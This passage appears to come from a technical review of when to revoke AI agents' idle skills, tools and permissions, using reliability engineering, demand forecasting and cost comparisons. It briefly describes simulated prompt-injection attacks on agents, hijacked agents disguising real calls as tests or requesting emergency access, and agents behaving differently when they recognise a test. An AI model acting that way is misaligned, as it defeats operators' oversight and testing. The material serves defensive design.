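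AutoRefine, a system by Libin Qiu and colleagues that turns an agent's past runs into skills, also did worse when the researchers stopped it from pruning and merging skills. Its pass rate fell from 35.6% to 31.1%. Because they turned off both at once, the result doesn't show how much pruning contributed.

### Systems that remove skills for low benefit

Most published systems don't base removal on non-use. Wang and colleagues list seven earlier methods for retiring skills. Four compare the agent's results with and without a skill, two use only the results with the skill, and one uses a trained model to decide. Usage counts can mislead in both directions, which is one reason to ignore them. In *Dynamic Agent Skills*, a survey of 124 papers, Li (2026) notes that agents can use skills often without benefiting much.

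Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) give another reason in *SELM*: the agent can't recover a deleted skill when a later task needs it. Their system gives each skill a usefulness score, a running average of how well the agent did on tasks where it had the skill. A model also reads records of the agent's work and votes for or against each skill. The system removes a skill if its score falls below a threshold or its net votes fall below zero. Not using a skill leaves its usefulness score unchanged.

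A good skill can score low on an average like this, and so be removed, because the agent uses it on hard tasks. If an agent solves 30% of its hardest tasks with a skill and would solve 10% without it, the skill has tripled the agent's success rate on those tasks, but its average score is still only 0.3.

Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, have their agent attempt each training task several times, giving or withholding each relevant skill at random. They measure a skill's benefit as the difference in success between attempts with it and attempts without it. Because both groups of attempts are at the same task, the task's difficulty can't distort the comparison. The system also favours skills with few recorded trials when it chooses what to show the agent, so a skill doesn't go unused just because it hasn't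 been tried yet.

This system keeps every new skill until it has taken part in a minimum number of comparisons, even if the library exceeds its size limit as a result. *Dynamic Skill Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a similar safeguard. On simulated household tasks, that system retires a skill only after the agent has used it at least 30 times and three checks in a row have shown almost no benefit.

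| System | Reason for removing a skill | Effect of non-use |
|---|---|---|
| Tam and colleagues | Five attempts without selection | Removes the skill |
| Hu and colleagues | Low average score on tasks that used it, or too many votes against it | Leaves the score unchanged |
| Zhu and colleagues | Harm, or no benefit once the model succeeds without it or the library is full | Postpones the decision |
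| Shen and colleagues | Almost no benefit in repeated trials | Postpones the decision |
| Wang and colleagues | The model does well without it on a task written for it | None, because every skill gets a test |

A skill that the agent never uses is removed first under Tam's rule, but it can stay indefinitely in the systems of Zhu and Shen or with Giampieri's tool.

Removing skills that gave little benefit improved results. In the household simulation, Zhu and colleagues' agent solved 78.1% of tasks, compared with 71.9% when the system never removed anything. Shen and colleagues' agent solved 87.5% with removal and 73.4% without it. In both experiments the model was still learning while the library changed, and the removals may have helped it learn. An agent whose model stays fixed might gain less.

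### Trials with and without a skill

Like Giampieri's replays, these trials compare an agent's success on the same tasks with and without a skill. Shen and colleagues' system runs them every ten training steps. It picks up to four recently used skills for particular kinds of household task, switches each one off, and reruns the tasks in which the agent had used it.

The effect of removing a skill didn't match how often the agent used it. Switching off a rarely selected cleaning skill cut success by 25 percentage points on the tasks that used it, while switching off two frequently selected skills made a difference of only 6 and 8 points.

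One comparison comes close to testing removal for non-use. A version of the system that kept its library at 38 skills, deleting the least recently used skill whenever it added a new one, solved 75.6% of the tasks, 11.9 percentage points less than the full method. But the fixed size also forced this version to add a skill whenever it retired one, while the full method ended with 21 skills. Deleting by recency therefore explains an unknown part of the gap.

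Trials have to remove skills one at a time. If two skills do the same job, switching off either one alone changes nothing, and an operator who acted on both results at once would delete both skills. Shen's system repeats its measurements after each removal, so it detects the value of the second skill once the first is gone.

The paper also proves a limit on the harm that a series of removals can do. The drop in the agent's average success rate is at most the sum, over all the removed skills, of

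q × (τ + ε)

Here q is the share of test tasks on which the agent uses the skill, τ is the benefit below which the system retires it, and ε is the largest likely error in the measured benefit. With n independent pairs of runs, and a chance δ that the error is larger than ε,

ε = √(2 ln(2/δ) / n)

This guarantee is weak with realistic numbers. Each household check draws on 32 tasks. Even if all 32 used the skill, ε at δ = 0.05 would be 0.48, so a skill that appeared useless could still be adding 48 percentage points to the agent's success. Reducing ε to 0.05 would take about 2,950 pairs of runs. The system smooths results over several checks, but this doesn't tighten the limit. Actual errors will usually be much smaller than this worst case, but the proof gives an operator little confidence in any single removal.

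The limit also assumes that removing a skill affects only the tasks that used it, and it covers only the kinds of task in the test set. For example, a skill for preparing yearly accounts could fail every trial on household chores, but the limit would not cover the damage to the accounts if the skill were removed.

### Skills that the model has absorbed

A skill may show no benefit in a trial either because the model has become good enough to do without it or because the model fails the task even with it. Wang and colleagues cite an evaluation of 49 public software-engineering skills, 39 of which made no difference to the pass rate. For 24 of those, the model passed every task with or without the skill. For the other 15, it failed some tasks and did no better with the skill.

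Wang and colleagues therefore test how well the model does on its own. For each skill, a different model writes a task that calls for the skill's content without revealing it. The model under test attempts the task three times without the skill, and a judge model scores the attempts. If the average score is at least 0.8 out of 1, they treat the skill as absorbed and retire it for that model.

One further condition is that some other model must do better on the task with the skill than without it, since otherwise a high score might only mean that the task was easy. Nearly half of the high scores came from tasks on which the skill helped no other model.

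For Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, the rule removed 26% of the 844 skills that had a valid test. In a second collection, where the researchers couldn't apply the extra condition, it removed 14%. Across three models, the rule removed 19% to 29% of the library. In separate runs, the remaining skills kept 91% to 97% of the library's benefit, compared with 70% to 80% when the same number of skills were removed at random.

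They then deleted skills from SkillsBench, a public set of agent tasks that come with skills. Removing the 18 skills that the rule picked did not detectably change the average score, while removing every skill lowered it by 19.1 points. This result is encouraging but imprecise. Only 17 of the 81 tasks lost any skills under the rule, and on those the results are compatible with a loss of up to about 11 points.

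Wang and colleagues argue against the more common rule of retiring a skill whenever its measured benefit is close to zero. In their collection, that rule removed 57.5% of the skills whose tasks the model failed both with and without help. Whether this is a mistake depends on why skills are being removed. If needing a skill means doing worse without it, the agent didn't need these skills. The best objection is that failure on one hard task is poor evidence, because the same skill might help on an easier one.

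Their own rule makes a different mistake, which is to retire some skills that still help. Of the 223 skills it retired for Qwen3.6-27B, 39 still raised the model's score by at least 0.1, even though the model could do well without them.

Like the selection counts in Tam's experiments, these verdicts depend on the model. Any two of the four models that Wang and colleagues tested had different verdicts for 14% to 23% of skills, and random variation between runs explained only a small part of this. Of the skills that a rule retired for one model, 19% to 32% still clearly helped another. An operator can't use a stronger model's results to decide which skills a weaker one needs, so the test has to be repeated for each model that will use the library.

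They recommend retiring a skill reversibly, for one model at a time, and keeping it in the shared collection. The score is an average over several pieces of knowledge, so a model that scores 0.8 may still lack one that matters. If the model fails both with and without the skill, they advise keeping the skill and marking it for repair. Hu and colleagues instead put retired skills in a "graveyard" that stops the system from reusing their names. This improved accuracy on spreadsheet tasks from 50.4% to 56.5%, presumably by keeping out bad skills that the system would otherwise have recreated. But it makes a mistaken removal harder to undo.

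### Errors that more runs can't fix

Repeating a trial reduces the effect of luck but doesn't help if the rule measures the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues prove this for the rule that retires skills with a benefit near zero, assuming the aim is to retire only what the model can do by itself.

Suppose a model passes a task 10% of the time, with or without the skill. The operator makes three runs each way and retires the skill if the two pass rates differ by less than 10 percentage points. With three runs, the rates have to be equal to meet that condition. This happens 59% of the time, and in the other 41% the operator keeps the skill because of chance variation. With 1,000 runs each way, the measured difference will almost certainly be close to zero, so the operator will almost certainly make the mistake of retiring a skill for a task the model usually fails.

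Using a single task causes another error that extra runs can't fix. If the task is unusually easy, running it 100 times gives a precise but unrepresentative result. Wang and colleagues estimate that running one task three times misclassifies 16.1% of skills, and running it nine times still misclassifies 15.2%. Running three different tasks once each misclassifies 11.4%, with only three runs in total. They suggest using the extra tasks for skills near the threshold, since one task is usually enough for a skill that scores close to 0 or 1.

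A biased judge can have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues cite research by Xing Zhang and colleagues on judges that pass work they should have failed. If a system retires skills for poor results, such a judge can hide those results and stop the system from retiring anything. More runs won't remove the bias if the same judge marks them.

### Taking tools away

*PRISM* applies trials to tools, with the aim of limiting what a hijacked agent can do. It defines how necessary a tool is for a task, given the agent's other tools, as

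chance of success with the tool − chance of success without it

The researchers estimate this in a sandbox, a copy of the agent's working environment that they can reset before every run. They use three public benchmarks with a total of 325 tasks and 160 tools. Even the benchmark with the fewest tools has 29, which allow over 500 million combinations, so testing every combination is impossible. Instead, the system makes 512 runs per benchmark with various tools missing and trains a model on the results to predict whether a task will succeed with any given set of tools. It concentrates the runs where the prediction is uncertain, the set is small, or the tools are dangerous.

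The system then groups similar tasks into roles, about seven on average. For each role, it chooses a set of tools meant to let most tasks succeed while leaving an attacker as few dangerous tools as possible. When a new task arrives, another model assigns it to a role based on the task's description. If the assignment is uncertain, the agent gets only the tools that the two most likely roles share and has to ask the user for the rest, which happened in 6.8% of sessions.

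For comparison, the researchers built roles from records of the agent's calls using two methods of role mining, an older technique for inferring from past records which permissions belong together.

| Method | Tools per role | Tasks completed | Dangerous tools an attacker could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 45.7 | 79.4% | 100% |
| Role mining | 21.4 | 64.2% | 59% |
| Role mining that allows for noisy records | 19.0 | 67.8% | 62% |
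| PRISM | 9.9 | 78.2% | 16% |

In the trials, removing 78.3% of the tools per role lowered the share of tasks completed by 1.2 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In 486 simulated prompt injection attacks on one of the benchmarks, the share that led to at least one dangerous action fell from 58.2% to 6.1%.

An assistant that investigates failed software releases shows why call records did worse. It had 47 tools and used the terminal in 31% of its runs to search log files, so a rule based on use would keep the terminal. When the researchers removed it, the assistant read copies of the logs in cloud storage and finished the job. Without the tool for reading cloud files, its success rate fell from 93% to 5%. The assistant could do without the terminal only because it still had the cloud tool, so this result wouldn't justify removing both.

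Role mining is harsher than an ordinary revocation rule because it looks for a small set of roles that roughly fits the records, which drops tools that the agent rarely calls but needs. A 90-day rule removes only tools with no calls in that period, so it would probably break fewer tasks than role mining did here, and it would still keep the terminal.

These tests used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. Success rates varied little among the four, which the researchers take as a sign that the method doesn't depend on the model. But all four date from 2024. A newer model may find more ways around a missing tool, or make good use of a tool that the older ones neglected, so its roles could be quite different.

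### Trial or waiting

A trial is much faster than an observation window. The 512 runs for one of PRISM's benchmarks take about 3.6 hours even one after another, while a 90-day rule removes nothing for the first three months. A trial also directly tests whether a tool is needed. When one or two tools were missing, predictions based on how often the agent called a tool were right about whether it was needed 66.8% of the time, compared with 88.7% for PRISM.

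Small benefits are hard to detect, however. If a skill raises an agent's success rate from 75% to 80%, an operator needs about 1,100 runs with the skill and 1,100 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With a few dozen runs, an operator can identify a tool whose loss stops the agent, like the one for reading cloud files, but will often miss one that helps occasionally.

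The bigger limitation, as with replays of saved tasks, is that a trial covers only the tasks someone thought to include. *PRISM* assumes that the mix of tasks stays stable, and warns that tools return a narrower range of results in a sandbox than in real use, which can make a removal look safer than it is. An operator can add a tax return or a failed server to the trial only after realising that the agent might face one.

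When a tool is rarely needed, whether a trial or the usage log gives better evidence depends on how many tasks the agent does. Suppose 1 task in 1,000 needs the tool. A trial on 300 tasks picked at random from the agent's work has a 26% chance of including such a task. An agent that does 100 tasks a day completes 9,000 in 90 days. If it uses the tool whenever it needs it, the chance that the log shows no use in that time is about 1 in 8,000, so the log is far more informative than the trial. An agent that does three tasks a day completes only 270 in 90 days, so a trial that takes an afternoon gives slightly more evidence than the log from those 90 days.

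## Capabilities held for rare emergencies

Some tools are worth keeping even if a log of 9,000 tasks shows that an agent hardly ever needs them. A standby capability is one that is valuable because it is available when something goes wrong. An agent that looks after a company's website might have standby capabilities for restoring the database from a backup, undoing a faulty software release, stopping a runaway process, and calling a human.

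Suppose the agent needs its restore tool once in ten years on average. By the Poisson formula, the chance of no use in five years is e^(−0.5), or 61%, so even an audit with a five-year window would probably remove the tool. If each use prevents a loss of 1,000 units of money, keeping the tool is worth 100 units a year. The operator has to compare that with the exposure cost, which is the expected harm and expense per year of leaving the capability in place. For example, a hijacked agent might use the tool to overwrite good data with an old copy. The tool is worth keeping if the operator puts the exposure cost at 30 units a year, but not at 150.

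The 1,000 units should be the difference the tool makes, which can be much less than the size of the disaster. If an engineer could restore the database by hand and limit the loss to 300 units, the agent's tool can avert at most 300 and is worth at most 30 units a year.

A long period without an emergency reduces the tool's estimated value if the operator was unsure how often emergencies happen, but 90 days has almost no bearing on the decision to remove it. Suppose the operator's initial estimate carries about as much weight as one emergency in ten years of records (a = 1 and b = 10 years in the gamma distribution used earlier). The tool's value then falls from 100 units a year to 98 after 90 days without an emergency, and to 67 after five years.

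### Failures that nobody notices

Engineers have long dealt with equipment that sits idle until an emergency, such as a valve that cuts off the fuel to a chemical plant. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, calls this low-demand mode. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, gives the condition from the 2001 edition, which is that the equipment is needed at most once a year and at most twice as often as it is tested.

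An emergency valve can be stuck for years before a test or an emergency reveals it, whereas people notice at once if a valve in daily use gets stuck. Engineers call this a dormant failure and look for it with scheduled proof tests. They then calculate the average probability of failure on demand, the chance that the equipment won't work if an emergency comes at a random moment.

Suppose dormant failures occur at a constant rate λ, and each test finds any failure and leads to a quick repair. At a time t after a test, the chance that the equipment has failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. It starts at zero and climbs to about λτ just before the next test, where τ is the interval between tests. The average is half of that peak:

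average probability of failure on demand ≈ λτ/2

At 0.02 failures a year, the average chance that the tool has failed when it is needed is 1% with yearly tests and 4% with tests every four years. HSE adds a rule of thumb that the expected number of emergencies between tests should be far below one, so that a test will usually reveal a failure before an emergency occurs. For the restore tool with yearly tests, the expected number is 0.1.

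An agent's tools probably fail more often than valves do, because credentials expire, suppliers change their interfaces and people move the backups. If such changes break the restore tool once a year on average, the approximation λτ/2 is too inaccurate for yearly tests. The exact average is 1 − (1 − e^(−λτ))/(λτ), which gives a 37% chance that the tool won't work when the agent needs it. Quarterly tests reduce this to 12% and monthly tests to 4%.

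More frequent tests also cost more. If a test costs c units and a working tool is worth V units a year, the yearly cost of testing plus the value lost to dormant failures is c/τ + Vλτ/2. This is lowest when

τ = √(2c/(Vλ))

With V = 100 and c = 1, the best interval between tests is a year for a tool that breaks 0.02 times a year, and about seven weeks for one that breaks once a year. The formula assumes that failures are equally likely at any time, so an operator should also test after any change to the model or the backup system.

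A test can detect only the kinds of failure it covers. HSE gives the example of a valve with 0.016 dangerous failures a year, in a plant that shuts down for a full test every four years. The valve's average probability of failure on demand is 3.2%. Adding a partial test every three months, which can detect the kinds of failure that make up 0.009 of the 0.016, lowers the average to 1.5%. Running the partial test every hour would barely lower it further, because the remaining kinds of failure stay hidden until the full test and contribute 1.4% by themselves.

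Checking every hour that the agent can log in to the backup service is a partial test of this sort. It won't reveal that the backups are empty, or that the agent doesn't think to restore one. The second problem is quite possible, given how often the agents in Liu's study failed to open relevant skills in a crowded library. In a full test, the operator would damage a copy of the database, send the agent the alert it would receive in a real emergency, and check the restored data.

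### Evidence from emergency generators

Nuclear power plants have diesel generators that run their safety equipment if grid power fails. *Enhanced Component Performance Study* (Ma, 2023) analysed 25 years of records from US plants, covering 234 generators in their main emergency power systems. The generators failed to start 282 times in 105,430 attempts, or 0.27% of the time.

Tests typically make up over 95% of those attempts, and hardly any were emergencies. Ma counted 597 occasions from 2003 to 2022 when a generator had to start because a safety circuit had lost power, and the generator started every time. That is roughly one such occasion per generator every eight years.

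By the rule of three, those 597 successes rule out only failure rates above 0.5%, so the emergencies alone say little about how reliable the generators are. The tests provide far more data, but a test might be easier than the real thing. Ma therefore checked whether failure rates drawn mostly from tests could predict what happened in emergencies:

| Stage | Emergency record | Failures predicted | Failures observed |
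|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | 597 attempts | 1.3 | 0 |
| Taking the load and running for the first hour | 347 attempts | 1.1 | 1 |
| Running after the first hour | 5,346 hours | 6.3 | 4 |

The predictions hold up well, although there were too few failures for the comparison to detect a modest difference. This is good evidence that tests can substitute for emergencies when the equipment does the same job in both. An agent's operator would have to make the test realistic for it to be as informative, and an agent that recognises a test might behave differently than it would in a real emergency.

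Starting is also the easier part of a generator's job. Ma estimates that in 2022 a given generator had a 2.2% chance of failing to do its job in an eight-hour emergency. More than half of that risk came from the time it spent out of service for tests, maintenance or repairs, which was about 1.35% of the hours when the reactor was running. An AI agent's operator can mostly avoid such downtime by testing a copy of the tool, which leaves the real one available.

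Finding a failure early matters because repairs are slow. Ma classed about 14 of every 15 generator failures as unrecoverable, and the median unplanned outage lasted 14.7 hours. NEI Magazine reports that foreign material caused a cylinder to fail at the Calvert Cliffs plant, shutting down the generator during a routine test. The same fault in a real power cut could easily have outlasted the emergency.

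Complete losses of outside power, which require all of a reactor's emergency generators to start, are much rarer than the partial losses in Ma's count. In *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events 2023 Update*, Johnson and Ma (2024) found 32 complete losses at running reactors from 2009 to 2023, or one for every 43 years of reactor operation, excluding cases in which the reactor kept running through the loss. None occurred in 2022 or 2023. An auditor who checked a single running reactor for 90 days would have a 99.4% chance of seeing no such event, but that would not be a reason to remove the generators.

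Plants also keep more generators than they need at any one time. Ma (2025), in *System Study*, estimates the chance that the whole emergency power system fails during a 24-hour emergency. The average is 0.30% at plants where either of two power sources is enough, and 0.04% at plants where any one of four or more is enough. Other differences in design may explain part of the gap. Still, a second way of restoring data is useful to an agent even if the first has always worked. It is much less useful if both rely on the same credential, because losing that credential would disable both.

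### Keeping tests out of the usage record

An operator should use a hazard analysis, not the usage log, to decide whether to keep a standby capability. The analysis lists what could go wrong, how often, and how much harm would follow. Periodic tests then show whether the capability still works. A failed test is a reason to repair the tool, but it has no bearing on whether the agent needs it.

Tests can make a usage log misleading. Each nuclear generator made about 18 attempts to start per year, nearly all of them tests. A 90-day rule that counted tests as use would keep every generator, whether or not it was needed. Anyone who used such a log to estimate demand would count about 18 emergencies a year instead of one every eight years.

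If the rule doesn't count tests as use, it will remove nearly every standby tool. The operator needs to label the tests and exempt the tool from the rule. The system that runs the tests should apply the labels. The agent should never apply them, because an attacker who had hijacked it could pass off real calls as tests.

### How stock managers forecast rare demand

Companies that stock spare parts face a similar problem. An aircraft part that nobody has ordered for years may still become essential, or a newer version may have replaced it for good. The standard forecasting method, which Croston published in 1972, keeps running averages of order size and of the interval between orders. Dividing the average size by the average interval gives the expected demand per month.

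Croston's method updates both averages only when an order arrives, so if orders stop, the forecast stays the same forever. Teunter, Syntetos and Babai (2011), in *Intermittent demand*, list this as one of its two important disadvantages. Their alternative, known as TSB, replaces the average interval with the probability p of an order in any given month, and updates it every month:

new p = β × (1 if an order arrived, otherwise 0) + (1 − β) × old p

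The constant β, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the latest month gets. Each month without an order multiplies the forecast by 1 − β, so the forecast shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Prestwich, Tarim and Rossi (2020), in *Intermittency and obsolescence*, propose a forecast that falls in a straight line instead. If orders used to come every m months on average, this forecast reaches zero after 2m/β months without an order.

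The value of β matters a great deal. Babai, Syntetos and Teunter (2014), in *Intermittent demand forecasting*, tested TSB on parts from the military and the car industry, with particular attention to this constant. According to Prestwich and colleagues, they showed that TSB's β should be roughly the β for Croston's method divided by m. For a part that customers used to order every four months, with β = 0.1 for the straight-line method and 0.025 for TSB, the forecasts fall as follows:

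| Time without an order | Croston | TSB | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% of the original forecast | 74% | 85% |
| 3 years | 100% | 40% | 55% |
| 5 years | 100% | 22% | 25% |
| 10 years | 100% | 5% | 0% |

An operator could use TSB instead of a fixed window for an agent's ordinary tools, since it requires only one number per tool. But β has to differ between tools. With the same β, the estimate for a tool used weekly takes longer to fall below a given threshold than the estimate for one used monthly, even though the same period without use is stronger evidence that the weekly tool has fallen out of use.

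The agent needs the restore tool every 120 months, and whether a forecast supports removing it depends almost entirely on β. With β = 0.1, the TSB forecast falls by 72% in the first year without an emergency. If the operator instead sets β to 0.1/120, it falls by 1%. The straight-line forecast with β = 0.1 takes 200 years to reach zero.

Forecast accuracy is a poor goal for an emergency tool. Prestwich and colleagues mention that always forecasting zero sometimes does well in experiments, although it isn't useful in general. For the restore tool, a forecast of zero would be right in 119 months out of 120, but an operator who removed the tool because of it would lack it in the one month it was needed. Prestwich and colleagues rank their own method best at handling obsolescence, but the analysis behind that ranking covers only parts for which demand really has ended, so it doesn't show how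 often a method would treat a part as obsolete when someone still needs it.

### Preventing abuse of the exemption

Almost any tool could be useful in some emergency, so owners can abuse an exemption for emergency tools. Someone who doesn't want an agent to lose its administrator access can always say that the agent needs it in case something breaks. An operator could require four things before granting an exemption:

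- A named event. "The customer database is corrupted" is specific enough to plan for and test, while "something breaks" isn't.
- An estimate of how often the event happens and how much loss the tool would avert, so that the operator can compare the tool's value with its exposure cost.
- An owner who is responsible for the estimate and the tests.
- A recent test that the agent passed using this tool. If the test is overdue, the exemption lapses.

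Specifying the emergency that a capability is held for often shows that a narrower capability would be enough. For example, recovering from a corrupted customer database requires permission to restore that database, but it doesn't justify administrator access to everything else.

Owners may exaggerate how often they expect emergencies, and the operator can pool the logs of many tools to detect inflated estimates that a single tool's log can't expose. Suppose an operator has exempted 30 tools, and each owner expects an emergency every two years, so the operator should see about 15 a year. If the emergencies are independent, the chance of a year with none is about 3 in 10 million, so a quiet year would show that the owners' estimates are too high overall. If each owner had said once in ten years, a quiet year would have a 5% chance and would be much weaker evidence. US nuclear plants also benefit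 from pooling, since a single reactor's record is too short to measure a rate of one event in 43 years.

Exaggerated losses are harder to detect. The operator can compare them with actual losses from past incidents, and ask what people would do if the agent didn't have the tool.

### Granting access only when an emergency happens

Even if a tool passes all of these checks, it may be better not to give the agent constant access to it. The operator could withhold it and grant access on request during an emergency. This removes most of the exposure, but it adds a delay and a risk that nobody answers the request.

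Suppose the loss from exposure is 30 units a year if the agent always has the restore tool and 2 if it gets the tool only on request. Waiting for approval adds 50 units to the loss in each emergency, and one request in 20 gets no answer in time, which means the full loss of 1,000. The average extra loss is 0.95 × 50 + 0.05 × 1,000, or about 98 units per emergency. At one emergency every ten years, that is about 10 units a year. The total loss with access on request is therefore about 12 units a year, compared with 30 if the agent always has the tool. If the delay added 500 units instead of 50, the total would be about 55, and the agent should keep the tool.

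The one-in-20 figure may be too optimistic, because the emergency itself can block the request. A fault in the company's login system might create the need for the tool and also prevent anyone from approving its use. Emergencies can also come in clusters. Johnson and Ma counted 43 complete losses of power at reactors from 2009 to 2023, including reactors that were shut down. Of these, 13 came from six incidents that each affected more than one reactor at a site. Similarly, if one fault affects a dozen agents, the person on duty gets a dozen requests at once.

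The approval process is therefore also a standby capability, and it needs proof tests, including some at night and at weekends. The approver should also confirm the emergency from a source other than the agent, such as the database's alarms, because a hijacked agent can request access as easily as one that is working properly.

The website agent has four standby capabilities, and it has to keep the ability to call a human because it can't request anything without it. A hijacked agent could use this capability to waste people's time or deceive them, but it does much less direct damage than the others. The agent should usually keep the ability to halt a process too, because a runaway process can do most of its harm before anyone approves a request. It should be able to halt only the processes it looks after. Whether it should keep the ability to undo a release is less clear. If a faulty release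 loses money every minute, the agent could have standing permission to return to the previous version but need approval to install an older one, which might bring back security holes. Access on request is usually better for restoring a large database, because a restore can destroy good data and can take hours, so waiting a few minutes for approval adds little to the loss.

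## Choosing a removal rule when errors cost different amounts

The comparison for the database-restore tool, which set the loss it would avert against its exposure cost, works for any capability. An operator should remove a capability if

chance of need within the horizon × cost of being without it < exposure cost over the horizon

The loss from being without the capability includes the delay to the task, the time someone spends restoring access, and any damage in the meantime. The chance that the agent will need the capability comes from a forecast, such as the ones for steady demand.

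The horizon should usually be the time until the operator next reviews the capability, because the operator can still remove it then. If the choice is between removing it now and removing it at the next review, the capability will be gone after that review either way, so only needs that arise before the review count. The exception is a job with a known date, for which the comparison has to run at least until that date.

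Suppose an agent has not used two of its permissions for 90 days. One lets it read the company's public price list, and the other lets it send payments. The operator reviews both every 90 days. Similar agents averaged one use of each a year, with a standard deviation of two, so the earlier formula gives each permission a 9.6% chance of being used before the next review.

| | Reading the price list | Sending payments |
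|---|---|---|
| Exposure cost over 90 days | 0.4 units | 30 units |
| Cost of being without it when needed | 20 units | 250 units |
| Expected cost of removing it after 90 idle days | 1.9 units | 24 units |
| Decision after 90 idle days | Keep | Remove |
| Idle time before removal is worthwhile | 2.7 years | 44 days |

The 30 units might come from a 1 in 1,000 chance, in any 90-day period, that a hijacked agent sends 30,000 units to a thief.

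The operator should remove the payment permission much sooner than the price-list permission, even though wrongly removing it is the more expensive mistake. Each permission should be removed once its chance of use falls below the exposure cost divided by the cost of being without the permission. That ratio is 12% for payments and 2% for the price list.

The payment decision is also more sensitive to the estimated loss. If being without that permission led to a loss of 320 units instead of 250, the operator should keep it for now. The price-list decision would change only if the loss fell from 20 units to about 4.

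Exposure costs are hard to estimate, and they depend on what else the agent can do. Parkinson and colleagues suggest rough weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for changing settings or other people's access. They then multiply the weight according to how many of three things the agent has, namely untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send information out or change things. The multiplier is 1.5 for one and 3 for two, and no agent may have all three. So permission to read private files may be fairly safe for one agent and dangerous for another that also reads strangers' messages. They concede that the absolute numbers are arbitrary, though the order need not be.

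### Removal that someone can undo

Soft removal means withdrawing a capability in a way that lets someone restore it quickly on request. A false revocation then delays a task instead of making it fail.

If restoring the price-list permission costs 4 units, the expected cost of removing it after 90 idle days falls from 1.9 units to 0.38. That is just below the exposure cost of keeping it, so the operator should remove it, and the right idle period before removal shrinks from 2.7 years to 80 days. If restoring the payment permission costs 20 units, the operator should remove it even if the agent is certain to need it once in the next 90 days, as long as someone removes it again after the payment.

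As with emergency access, these savings disappear if the agent automatically gets a permission back whenever it asks. Parkinson and colleagues recommend basing the explanation shown to the approver on facts held by the system that issues credentials, not on the agent's own statements.

Obsidian recommends a test mode that logs violations without blocking them. When a rule removes permissions based only on non-use, each logged violation is a use of an idle permission, so two weeks of this logging provide the same evidence of use as extending the observation window by two weeks. The logging also catches mistakes in the policy itself, such as the faulty policy in AWS's experiment that denied every action for all six roles.

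Disabling a capability before deleting it is better than deleting it immediately, because exposure still falls at once and people complain if something stops working. The University of Michigan waits 30 days between disabling and deleting its service accounts. A job that runs once a year usually wouldn't fail within those 30 days, so the gap should be much longer.

### Android's automatic reset

Android phones apply soft removal on a very large scale. Since Android 11, they have reset the permissions of apps unused for "a few months". According to Android Developers' *App hibernation*, a reset has the same effect as the user choosing "Deny". From Android 12, phones also hibernate these apps, which stops them from running in the background and clears their temporary files. The Android Open Source Project describes hibernation as reversible. The app's data stays intact, and the user gets a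 notification listing the affected apps.

Opening the app ends its hibernation but doesn't restore its permissions, which the user has to grant again. It makes sense for the phone to end hibernation automatically, since that is harmless, and to leave the risky step of restoring permissions to a person.

Android measures the use of apps, not of individual permissions. Someone who opens a messaging app every day will never trigger a reset of its camera permission, even if they have never taken a photo with it. Android also applies the same waiting time to every app on the phone, whether it is a torch app or a banking app, which a comparison of the harm from each kind of error would rarely support.

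Calls from other software count as use, which protects keyboards and password managers. Apps that manage company devices are exempt, and an app that works mainly in the background, such as one that reports family members' locations, can ask its user for an exemption.

*What's new in Android Privacy* (N-Marandi, May 2021) reported that Android had reset permissions for 8.5 million apps in 14 days, presumably counting every copy of an app on every phone. Neither the announcement nor the developer documentation gives the share of those permissions that users later restored, which an operator would need to judge how often the rule is wrong.

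The field study *I do (not) need that Feature!* (Prange, Knierim and colleagues, 2024) provides only indirect evidence. The researchers monitored 132 people's phones for two weeks and recorded 1,802 revoked permissions and 1,064 granted ones. Half of the participants had a version of Android with automatic resets, but the monitoring software couldn't directly distinguish a reset from a user's own decision. Only 32 of the 808 revocations on those phones affected apps that nobody used during the study, so automatic resets probably caused few of the 808. The grants included permissions for newly installed apps, so their total isn't a count of restored permissions.

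In the same study, participants asked about a permission that was switched off correctly answered that it was off only 34% of the time. With soft removal, people may therefore not realise that an app has lost a permission until the app fails to do something.

### A rule that needs no forecast

An operator with no good forecast can still limit the damage from a wrong decision by using a method from the ski-rental problem. In that problem, someone who doesn't know how many days they will ski must decide each day whether to rent skis or buy a pair. Antoniadis, Coester and colleagues (2021) explain in *Learning-Augmented Dynamic Power Management with Multiple States via New Ski Rental Bounds* that an idle computer presents the same problem. It uses power while awake, but waking it from sleep also takes energy. Keeping an idle capability is like leaving the computer awake, and restoring a removed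 one is like waking it up.

The rule is to keep the capability until its accumulated exposure cost equals the cost of restoring it, and then remove it. If exposure costs 1 unit a day and restoration costs 60 units, the window is 60 days. The table compares this with other rules, with all costs in units:

| Next need | Best possible | 60-day window | 90-day window | Removal at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
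| After 10 days | 10 | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| After 50 days | 50 | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| After 61 days | 60 | 120 | 61 | 60 |
| After a year | 60 | 120 | 150 | 60 |
| Never | 0 | 60 | 90 | 0 |

The "best possible" column shows the total for an operator who knows in advance when the next need will come. If the need returns, the total with the 60-day window is never more than twice that.

To prove it, let E be the exposure cost per day, C the cost of restoration, and x the number of days until the next need. An operator who knew x could either keep the capability until then, at a cost of Ex, or remove it at once and restore it when needed, at a cost of C. The lowest possible cost is the smaller of the two.

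If x is at most C/E, the capability is still in place when the agent needs it, and the operator's total loss is Ex, the lowest possible. If x is larger, exposure has already caused a loss of C by the time the capability is removed, and restoring it adds another C. The total is then 2C, twice the lowest possible loss of C.

If the need never returns, the best choice was to remove the capability immediately, with no loss. Under the rule, the operator incurs C in exposure and nothing for restoration, so the loss is at most C, or 60 units here.

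No other fixed window has a better guarantee. With a window of w days, the worst case is a need that comes just after the removal, which costs Ew + C. The best possible cost is the smaller of Ew and C, so the worst case costs more than twice the best whenever the two differ. The guarantee also applies to each gap between uses separately, so it holds for the whole life of a capability that the agent keeps needing.

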